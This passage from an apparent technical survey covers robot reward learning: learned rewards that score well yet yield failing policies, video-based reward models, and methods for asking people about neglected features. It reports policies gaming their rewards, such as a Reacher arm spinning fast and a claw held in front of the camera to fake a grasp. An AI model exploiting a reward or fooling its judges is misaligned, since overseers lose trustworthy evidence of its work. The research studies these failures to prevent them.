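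Correcting for what the judge believes only sometimes helps. Suppose a camera films the coffee task from an angle that shows whether the cup tips but not how close the arm comes to the laptop, and the judge thinks the arm is equally likely to be near or far. With weights w₁ for an upright cup and w₂ for distance from the laptop, the judge values an upright clip at w₁ + w₂/2 and a tipped one at w₂/2. The difference is w₁. Because w₂ cancels out of every comparison, even a program that models the judge's belief perfectly cannot learn it. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited answers determine the returns only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible record.

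Where no such change exists, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. In four small tests on the software tasks, a program that modelled the judge's belief found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. The theory predicted remaining ambiguity in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck. For the coffee task, adding a second camera pointed at the laptop is simpler than modelling the judge's beliefs, provided someone already suspects that the laptop matters.

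## Learned rewards that fit the data and still choose the wrong behaviour

The theorems on demonstrations and comparisons assume unlimited data with good coverage. Real data sets are finite and contain mostly ordinary attempts at the task. Researchers usually check a reward model, meaning a network fitted to such data, by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the model predicts correctly. This tests the model on behaviour like that in the training set. But a policy trained on the model may behave differently, because training moves it towards whatever the model scores highest.

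Suppose a robot feeds a person, and d is the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The intended reward is −|d|. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every recorded run, a reward of −d gives each run the same return as −|d|, so comparing runs cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the spoon goes behind the head in a few runs, and those runs appear in 2% of the held-out pairs of runs, a model that uses −d could get all of those pairs wrong and still score 98%. A policy trained on that model earns more reward the further it moves the spoon behind the head.

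### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the two-jointed Reacher arm and two assistive tasks, feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get varied behaviour, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program compared every possible pair of 324 runs (52,326 pairs) and picked the run with the higher true reward. They then fitted a network to these choices and trained policies on it for a million steps.

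| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher return than the good one (45 versus 3 in Reacher), so poor policy training does not explain these results.

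The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the data, joint speeds were slightly higher when reward was high, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. As a made-up example, if each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward and speeds in the data stay below 5, speed adds at most 0.05 per step. At a speed of 200 it adds 2, which could easily outweigh reaching the target. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, as in the example above. The scratching robot swung the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this error reward confusion, because the model relies on something that merely accompanies success.

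All 52,326 comparisons come from the same 324 runs, so they contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. More data did help with feeding, which succeeded only 6% of the time with 780 comparisons from 40 runs. The success rate for scratching stayed close to zero at every dataset size.

Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This greatly improved performance on Reacher but did not help with feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward. For scratching, the model had all the measurements it needed but failed to combine them to recognise a scratch, which requires contact at a new point without too much force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

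Hiding a relevant input was very damaging. In a separate feeding comparison, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4% when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot could feed someone well without tracking the food, but nobody could learn what feeding well meant without tracking it. (The 97% is also far above the 60% in the table, which suggests that results depend heavily on details of the set-up.)

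Policies also became much worse when a simulated judge following the Bradley-Terry rule mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In theory, how often a judge errs shows how much better one clip is than another. The theorems behind this assume unlimited data, so these results don't contradict them, but the theorems are of little use to someone with a few thousand answers.

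Distance to the true reward can mislead in the same way as accuracy. In the feeding task, the EPIC distance on the training data was 0.136 for a reward learned from noisy answers and 0.165 for one learned from perfect answers, so the noisy one looked closer to the true reward. On the behaviour that policies reached during training, the order reversed, with 0.164 for the noisy one and 0.130 for the other. A researcher can make the second measurement only after training a policy, and only if the true reward is available.

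Two obvious remedies failed. The first penalised behaviour that another network judged to be unlike the training data, but the policies exploited that network too, and performance got worse. For the second, the researchers ran 50 rounds in which they added comparisons involving ten new runs of the latest policy, then updated the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Christiano's team had found that continued labelling prevented this kind of exploitation, so it evidently works in some settings but not others.

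The half-cheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the good policy scored about the same under the learned reward as the policy trained on that reward, and with 52,326 it scored well above it. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input to the network.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward

Even on the half-cheetah, a learned reward can fail if its data come from a different source. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward side by side. They call this policy the sampler because it supplies the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward and trained new agents, called relearners, on it from scratch. In each run, a program answered 2,000 comparisons. They varied how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million steps, with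 ten runs per setting and five relearners per run.

Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. The likely reason, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a well-trained sampler produces mostly clips of good running, so the network gets few examples of the stages between flailing and running that a new agent has to go through. The hypothesis fits the better half-cheetah result above, where the data ranged from expert to random behaviour.

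The problem is easier to inspect in a 20 × 20 grid, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one. The true reward favours staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the learned reward for the outside room was almost unconstrained, and the network gave some outside squares very high values. Some relearners went to those squares and earned almost no true reward.

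When the researchers averaged five networks instead of using one, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. A chance high value in one network is unlikely to appear at the same square in the other four. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks cuts their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But averaging does not reduce errors that all the networks share. Five networks fitted to runs with the spoon in front of the face would probably all assign higher rewards to moving the spoon further back.

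Someone who needs a policy only for the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned at most a policy, not a reward. Anyone who wants to use the reward on a different robot or with a stronger algorithm can test it by retraining, which needs no further human answers. However, the experiments are small, and longer sampler training did not make the relearners noticeably worse in a simpler 10 × 10 grid.

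### The claw in front of the camera

A policy can also find behaviour that the judges themselves get wrong. In the project that produced the hopper's backflip, OpenAI tried to teach a robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its claw in front of the object, which looked like a grasp because, as Dharna and colleagues explain, the judges watched from a single camera viewpoint.

Any judge who saw the spinning arm would mark it down, but here the reward model could predict the judges' answers perfectly and still be wrong. More answers from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the error. This is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This gave the judges better evidence without changing the learning algorithm, but it depended on someone noticing that the robot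 was not holding anything.

### Scoring video against an instruction

Collecting comparisons for every new task is slow, so many robotics researchers use general-purpose reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and score each frame. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three of them. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, such as clips that partly run backwards. GVL uses a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to judge progress frame by frame. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on automatically generated progress labels.

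Tian and colleagues tested the models on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run several policies on the same real-robot task and score each run from 0 to 100. They measured how often a model's total score put two runs in the same order as the person's score did, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects, and 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools. In a separate example, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the run high scores.

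Training on successes makes this kind of error likely. The usual training target at frame t of a demonstration with T frames is t/T. Suppose the right score is

p − v × c,

where p is progress, c is 1 once the robot has hit something and 0 before that, and v is the penalty. In a successful run c is always 0, so every value of v fits equally well, including zero. The meaning of p is open too, because elapsed time, the hand's closeness to the lid and real progress all rise together when nothing goes wrong. Playing the video backwards helps a little, but it shows a lid going back onto a pot, not a lid hitting a bowl.

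A common test of these models has the same gap. It measures how well the scores correlate with time in successful videos, so a model that only counted frames would get a perfect 1. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show how little this test reveals. They trained versions of their reward model with and without examples of failure, then tested them on scenes not in the training data. The last column compares each version's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful runs with the correct ranking, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no relation.

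| Training data | Correlation with time in successful videos | Agreement with the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels on successes | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus comparisons without failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation barely changed while the agreement doubled. Failed runs have no obvious progress labels, so Robometer learns from them by comparison, where it should prefer a successful run to a failed one for the same instruction. Comparisons that used rewound videos and runs of other tasks as the worse option, instead of failed runs, also helped.

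### What failure data adds

Tian and colleagues argue that the field should collect and publish far more examples of bad robot behaviour. To test the idea without retraining anything, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures such as missing the object are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a score for every frame of a failed run.

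Nobody had written such scores, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the worse run's scores from that set. The examples showed failures typical of the task under test, so the gains apply to tasks whose usual failures somebody has already recorded.

They also answer several objections. One is that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the internet. They reply that these are a poor substitute for robot failures with human judgements attached, and the test results support them. Another is that a model could report when it is uncertain. They reply that without failures to test it on, nobody can measure how often a model approves of one. A third is that video leaves out force and touch. They reply that people judge these runs well without either. That answer is fair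 for a spilled nut or a toppled bowl, but less so for the itch-scratching robot whose dangerous pressure on a patient's arm did not show on video.

Newer reward models also train on failures. Robometer was trained on over a million runs, many of them unsuccessful, from 21 kinds of robot. With its scores as the reward, a real robot arm's success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%. With an earlier model, RoboReward, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

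*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 124,354 simulated runs of 85 tasks, of which 85,969 failed. It labelled 29,500 runs with what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered. A language model drafted the labels, which agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time in a sample. The reward model trained on them predicts progress, success and the type of failure, and the reward subtracts a penalty for predicted failures.

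Policies for five tasks started at 38.0% success. Training with the penalties raised this to 50.6%, but training with a similar reward model that predicted only progress and success raised it to just 40.0%. The simpler model was slightly more accurate about progress, with an average error of 0.086 against 0.096, so accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy success. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised it to 40.8%. Since that signal defines success in these tasks, the penalties must have helped by making the tasks easier to learn, not by describing the goal better.

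Zhao and colleagues also tested older models on their data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Robometer reached 0.75 and their own model reached 0.995. The comparison favours their model because it had trained on other runs of the same tasks, but the result still suggests that even a million runs leave out many failures.

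### Success and failure that rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in Robometer. They trained policies for a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above it was partly open. The initial policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper one instead in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

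| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Two standard checks missed the problem. Success rose, and Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's runs was a respectable 0.850. But between successes and wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, little better than guessing. The overall figure is an average over both kinds of failure, and only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer:

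0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The other failures mostly made little progress and were easy to recognise, so they dominated the average.

Training increases both outcomes for a simple reason. If a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, the best policy gives each run a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(k × score),

where k grows as the penalty weakens. For small k, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all runs. Here the averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every run had the average score of its group, k = 2 would give 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured rates were about 27% and 25%. A reward can therefore rank success above the wrong drawer and still make the wrong drawer more common,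 as long as both beat the clumsy attempts they replace.

This gives a check that needs no training. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they would replace. This takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one study, the check correctly predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause trouble, and in that arrangement the robot went from stacking the wrong cube in 20% of runs to doing so in 69%. The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer, but only to 10% after training on the completion signal.

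They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, they returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place, rendered the video again, and scored the new video with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, similar to the results with the completion signal. For future reward models, they recommend training on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer had been trained on runs paired with the wrong instruction, but it had learned to recognise the kind of task without learning which drawer the instruction referred to.

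Both the check and the repair depend on someone having anticipated that the robot might act on the wrong objects. If a robot opened the correct drawer hard enough to damage it, the check would still count that as a success, and resetting the other drawers would not change the robot's score.

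## Finding the neglected features and asking about them

Resetting the drawers an instruction doesn't mention, or hiding joint speeds from a reward model, works only if someone already suspects which part of the scene is causing the problem. In two papers from 2026, Merker and colleagues try to get the robot to find the gap in its own training data and ask the person about it.

### Indifference and inattention

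In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues start from the model in which a person's attention to a feature, βᵢ, multiplies its weight, wᵢ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

The table applies the formula to the three coffee paths. P1 is good on both features, P2 passes close to the laptop, and P3 tips the cup. The indifferent person has reward H1, and the distracted person has reward H2 but is concentrating on the cup.

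| | Weights (cup, laptop) | Attention (cup, laptop) | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent person | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Distracted person | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Indifferent, now focusing on the laptop | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Distracted, now focusing on the laptop | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | 47% | 6% | 47% |

The first two rows are identical, so no number of ordinary demonstrations can distinguish these two people. Asking them to focus on the laptop changes their attention but not their weights, so they then behave differently. If three new demonstrations all avoid P2, the odds that the demonstrator is the person who cares about the laptop rise from even to about 73 to 27.

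The last row also shows why the robot should not simply pool the new demonstrations with the old ones. This person tips the cup 47% of the time while concentrating on the laptop, so a learner that assumed the person attends equally to everything would conclude that spills hardly matter to them.

### From variance to a question

The method has five steps:

1. The robot computes the variance of each feature across the initial demonstrations. People who control a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range, so a wide spread suggests neglect.
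2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for demonstrators who do not. To build these, the researchers simulated a demonstrator for every possible subset of features, with high attention to the features in the subset and none to the rest.
3. A language model, GPT-5.2, removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The distance to an apple also varies widely, but there is no point in asking about it.
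4. The robot picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances and names them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."
5. The person gives new demonstrations, and the robot fits one set of weights to both sets. It assumes low attention to the named features in the first set and high attention in the second, and the reverse for the other features.

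A feature's variance is hard to interpret without the reference distributions. Suppose laptop distance is normally distributed, with a typical variance of 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they do not. A variance of 3 over ten demonstrations then favours neglect by about 49 to 1, but a variance of 2 favours it by less than 2 to 1.

Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to requests. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. With one neglected feature, the method beat requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases and came close to a version that had the right answer from the start. With two neglected features, it still beat them, but by varying amounts. With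 four irrelevant objects on the table, it matched or beat requests about randomly chosen features in every case.

When the neglected feature was height above the table, the score was unusually high before the robot asked anything, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. A neglected feature is therefore not always worth asking about.

The simulated people followed the same formula that the method assumes, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the variance test works with real people. That test could fail, for example, if the laptop stands next to a person whom the demonstrator carefully avoids, because the distance to the laptop will then be steady too and may look well taught. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variances as independent when features are often correlated. A feature can also stay constant because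 the scene gives it no room to vary, and its low variance is then no evidence of attention unless the reference simulations had the same restriction.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug along the path that scored highest under its current reward. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

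These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and they depend on the separate attention levels in step 5. The researchers used those levels only in the third condition, because it was the only one in which they had told people what to focus on. When they used the levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they left them out of the third condition, its reward fell by 0.017, much as it did in the others. The explanation therefore helped mainly by letting the learner interpret the demonstrations correctly.

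When the robot's explanation named the distance to the human, laptop distance varied more than three times as much between participants as in the unguided condition, which suggests that they were less careful about features the robot had not mentioned. People who only watched the robot's path often misidentified the neglected feature.

The question itself was underspecified. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show how close the arm could safely go, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible, so their demonstrations shifted the reward in opposite directions.

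The study also could not test whether the method separates indifference from inattention. Merker and colleagues told everyone in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Someone who is indifferent might keep away from the laptop simply because the question suggests they should. The researchers propose asking first whether the feature matters, which seems a sensible safeguard. Explanations did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and equal numbers of people preferred the explanation and watching the robot's path.

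### Choosing a question by expected information

Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who already struggled to demonstrate the feature. Choosing between two clips is easier, and the robot can fit a reward to those choices with the Bradley-Terry model. However, the robot has to decide which clips to show.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the question whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. For two options, the expected volume is

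1 − (p_A² + p_B²),

where p_A and p_B are the robot's predicted probabilities for the two answers. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot cannot predict the answer at all. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that two identical clips therefore achieve the best possible score. The rule had worked in practice, they explain, because the optimiser usually settled on some other question. It still tended to produce pairs that people could hardly tell apart. To find out how fast a robot should reach for a plate, for example, it might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

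Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected information about the weights:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. E averages over the weights w that are still possible. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be, given their own reward. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the robot cannot predict the answer.

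In the coffee example, suppose the robot gives H1 and H2 even odds, and β = 1:

| Question | Chance of first option under H1 | Under H2 | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information (bits) | Volume score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 or P2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| P1 or P3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |
| P2 or P3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
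| P1 or P1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

P1 and P3 differ only in whether the cup tips, and both rewards give an upright cup the same weight, so the person's choice between them provides no information about the laptop. P1 and P2 differ only in the distance to the laptop. If the person picks P1, the probability of H2 rises from 50% to 64%, and if they pick P2, it falls to 19%.

Settling the matter would take 1 bit, so the robot needs at least eight questions like this one. The value is low because a person with H1 has no preference between P1 and P2 and picks at random. Adding an "about equal" button raises the value of the question from 0.13 to 0.17 bit, with the threshold that Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations.

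The same measure gives a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop as soon as no question is worth more than its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for information minus penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bit per question. If the first answer is P1, the next question is worth 0.12 bit, so the robot asks it. If the first answer is P2, no remaining question is worth more than 0.09 bit, so the robot stops, with a 19% chance that the laptop matters. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to damage the laptop, which the rule does not include.

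In four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues needed fewer questions to recover simulated users' weights when they chose questions to maximise information rather than to remove volume. People also rated the information-maximising questions as easier in a driving simulation, a tossing simulation and a test on a real Fetch robot. In the two simulations, they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

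Researchers still use the rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural network rewards, which makes the remaining possibilities harder to sample. But *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that late in learning, the most informative pairs may show behaviour with almost no reward, so users see no sign that the robot is getting better.

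### Answers from people who miss the difference

Even a well-chosen pair of clips does not help if the person fails to notice how they differ. Someone who overlooks the laptop will choose between P1 and P2 at random. A robot that assumes full attention will treat these random choices as evidence that the person is indifferent to the laptop. Ten answers split evenly between P1 and P2 lower the probability of H2 from 50% to about 1%.

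Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and proves that passively collected answers cannot in general separate the two. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers the robot needs to learn which option is better. Choosing questions cleverly does not compensate if attention stays the same.

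Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right in every comparison, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

### A prior that is flat where the teaching failed

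*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) combines the diagnosis of neglected features with information-based questions. An established method, from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), infers an initial belief about the reward from demonstrations and refines it with comparisons. Merker and colleagues point out that the robot then inherits the errors in the demonstrations and has to use its first questions to correct them.

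Suppose the distracted coffee carrier takes P1 five times and P2 five times. A robot that assumes the carrier is paying full attention lowers the probability of H2 from 50% to 0.8%. Asking about P1 and P2 would then yield only about 0.004 bit of information on average, so the robot has little reason to ask, even though it needs the answer. If it did ask, the person would have to choose P1 nine times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

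Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before asking anything. They summarise it as a Gaussian, a bell curve over the weights with a mean and a spread for each feature, and treat three groups of features differently:

| Features | What happens to the belief |
|---|---|
| Well taught | Mean and spread stay as the demonstrations left them |
| Neglected | The belief becomes flat, so only the answers determine the weight |
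| Irrelevant | The mean becomes zero, with a narrower spread the more often a language model calls the feature irrelevant in ten queries |

In the coffee example, the edit returns H1 and H2 to even odds, so the question about P1 and P2 is again worth 0.13 bit. The information rule then automatically selects questions about the neglected features, because those are the uncertain ones.

They tested this with a simulated arm in two scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the kitchen scene, when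 the teacher had neglected the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Using the Gaussian summary without the edits performed worse than the standard method, so the gain comes from the edits. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

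Merker and colleagues found the same pattern with a real Franka arm carrying a knife, although they learned the rewards offline in a simulation of the kitchen. When the initial teaching had neglected the cat, the arm using the standard method still carried the knife close to it after ten questions, while the arm using the edited prior kept its distance.

### When explanations help and when they hurt

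The robot can also add an explanation to each question, naming the neglected feature and asking the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answer assuming the person paid no attention to any other feature.

In simulation, explanations often reduced performance. The standard method did worse with them than without them in all four settings. With the edited prior and one neglected feature, performance rose quickly, peaked after a few questions, and then declined. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference.

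The decline occurs because the answers contain no information about trade-offs. A person with H2 who focuses on the laptop chooses P3 over P2 88% of the time, although they consider the two equally good overall. The robot learns that they want distance from the laptop, but not how many spills that distance is worth. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Two equally important features would each have a weight of about 0.71. If answers about the laptop push the laptop feature's weight to 0.95, the weight on keeping the cup upright can be at most 0.31.

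In a test with real people, twelve participants answered ten questions per task in a simulated coffee scene, with and without the edited prior and with and without explanations. The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

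The difference probably arises because the simulated people attended to every feature when they had no explanation, so an explanation could only take information away. Real people miss features, and an explanation can direct them to those. But the study stopped at ten questions, which may be too early to see a decline. Some participants noticed the missing trade-off themselves. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the neglected features become clear, but do not say when.

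Comparisons did require less physical effort. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on the same 100-point scale, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study where people moved the arm by hand. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

### Saying in words what matters

People can also tell the robot what matters before it has to ask. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state is a list of 19 numbers giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the table, laptop and person. GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0) to the instruction, and training adds the penalty

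Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with sⱼ perturbed) − r(s)|,

which discourages the learned reward r from changing when an irrelevant number changes. This matters most with few demonstrations, when a network can easily latch onto a coincidence, such as the table's height in the scenes where the person happened to stand nearby.

Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with a reward network that takes the instruction as an extra input. Masked IRL was up to 15% better at predicting which of two trajectories had the higher true reward, and it reached comparable performance with up to 4.7 times less data. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly with the language model's marks, because the network cannot recover a number deleted by mistake. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations strongly support it.

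Instructions can be ambiguous too. If someone says only "Stay away", another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. It found the intended meaning 76.4% of the time on a small set of single-feature preferences. With vague instructions, 53% of the numbers marked as relevant were in fact relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification, compared with 79% when the instruction was clear from the start.

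Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL on a real Franka arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. For each learned reward, they measured how far its highest-rated trajectory fell short of the best one. Masked IRL reduced this shortfall by 44.8% with the language model's marks and by 59.4% with perfect marks, so errors in the marks noticeably limited the improvement.

Language and demonstrations are useful together because they fail in different ways, but a distracted person may neglect the laptop in both. If the instruction mentions only the cup, the mask may label the laptop's position irrelevant, and training then pushes the reward towards ignoring it. This mistakes missing evidence about the laptop for indifference to it, an error the variance test is meant to detect.

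### Errors in the diagnosis

The two errors in diagnosing neglected features do unequal harm. If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it throws away good evidence. Merker and colleagues observed a resulting drop in performance before the first question, which lasted until the answers had replaced the lost evidence. If the robot misses a neglected feature, it keeps its wrong belief, few questions address that belief, and the explanations direct the person's attention elsewhere. The language model's filter can do the same damage by labelling a relevant feature irrelevant. A robot that can ask a few extra questions should therefore lean towards flagging too many features.

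The user studies do not show how often real diagnoses go wrong. In the second study, a simulated teacher provided the initial demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues gave the method the correct grouping of features. Nobody has yet reported a test in which the robot diagnoses people's teaching and those same people answer its questions.

The method would also be harder to use on larger problems. The simulated scenes had at most eight features, four of them relevant. The reference distributions require simulating every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets grows from 16 with four features to more than a million with 20.

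All three methods also start from a scene description that somebody else has chosen. This can cause problems even when the description includes the right object. In the kitchen example, the stove feature measured distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as well away from it.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the list of features change. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for laptop distance, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. In a small navigation test, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The approach needs a person to notice the problem and say so.

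Moving the objects can also show which feature matters. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), learners that saw only corrections to the robot's path associated the feature with the area where the laptop and the cup had started, and none learned that it concerned the laptop. When the researchers moved the laptop away, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one.

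## Acting when several rewards remain possible

A robot may stop asking questions because the next answer isn't worth the effort of getting it, and still assign a 19% probability to the laptop mattering. It then has to choose how to carry the coffee. Several methods keep the whole range of possible rewards and look for behaviour that works reasonably well across them, rather than acting only on the most likely one.

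### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out for rewards that a designer writes by hand. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. Let w be the intended weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment. The likelihood is

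P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β now measuring how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns it into a distribution over the intended weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining credit merely because it scores all behaviour highly.

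Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. Another treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

Alice's site has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and its distribution stays as it was before she wrote the reward. Her reward narrows down only the weights on grass and dirt.

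The planner then draws a set of weights from this distribution and picks the trajectory τ with the best worst case:

maximise over τ the minimum over sampled w of w · φ(τ).

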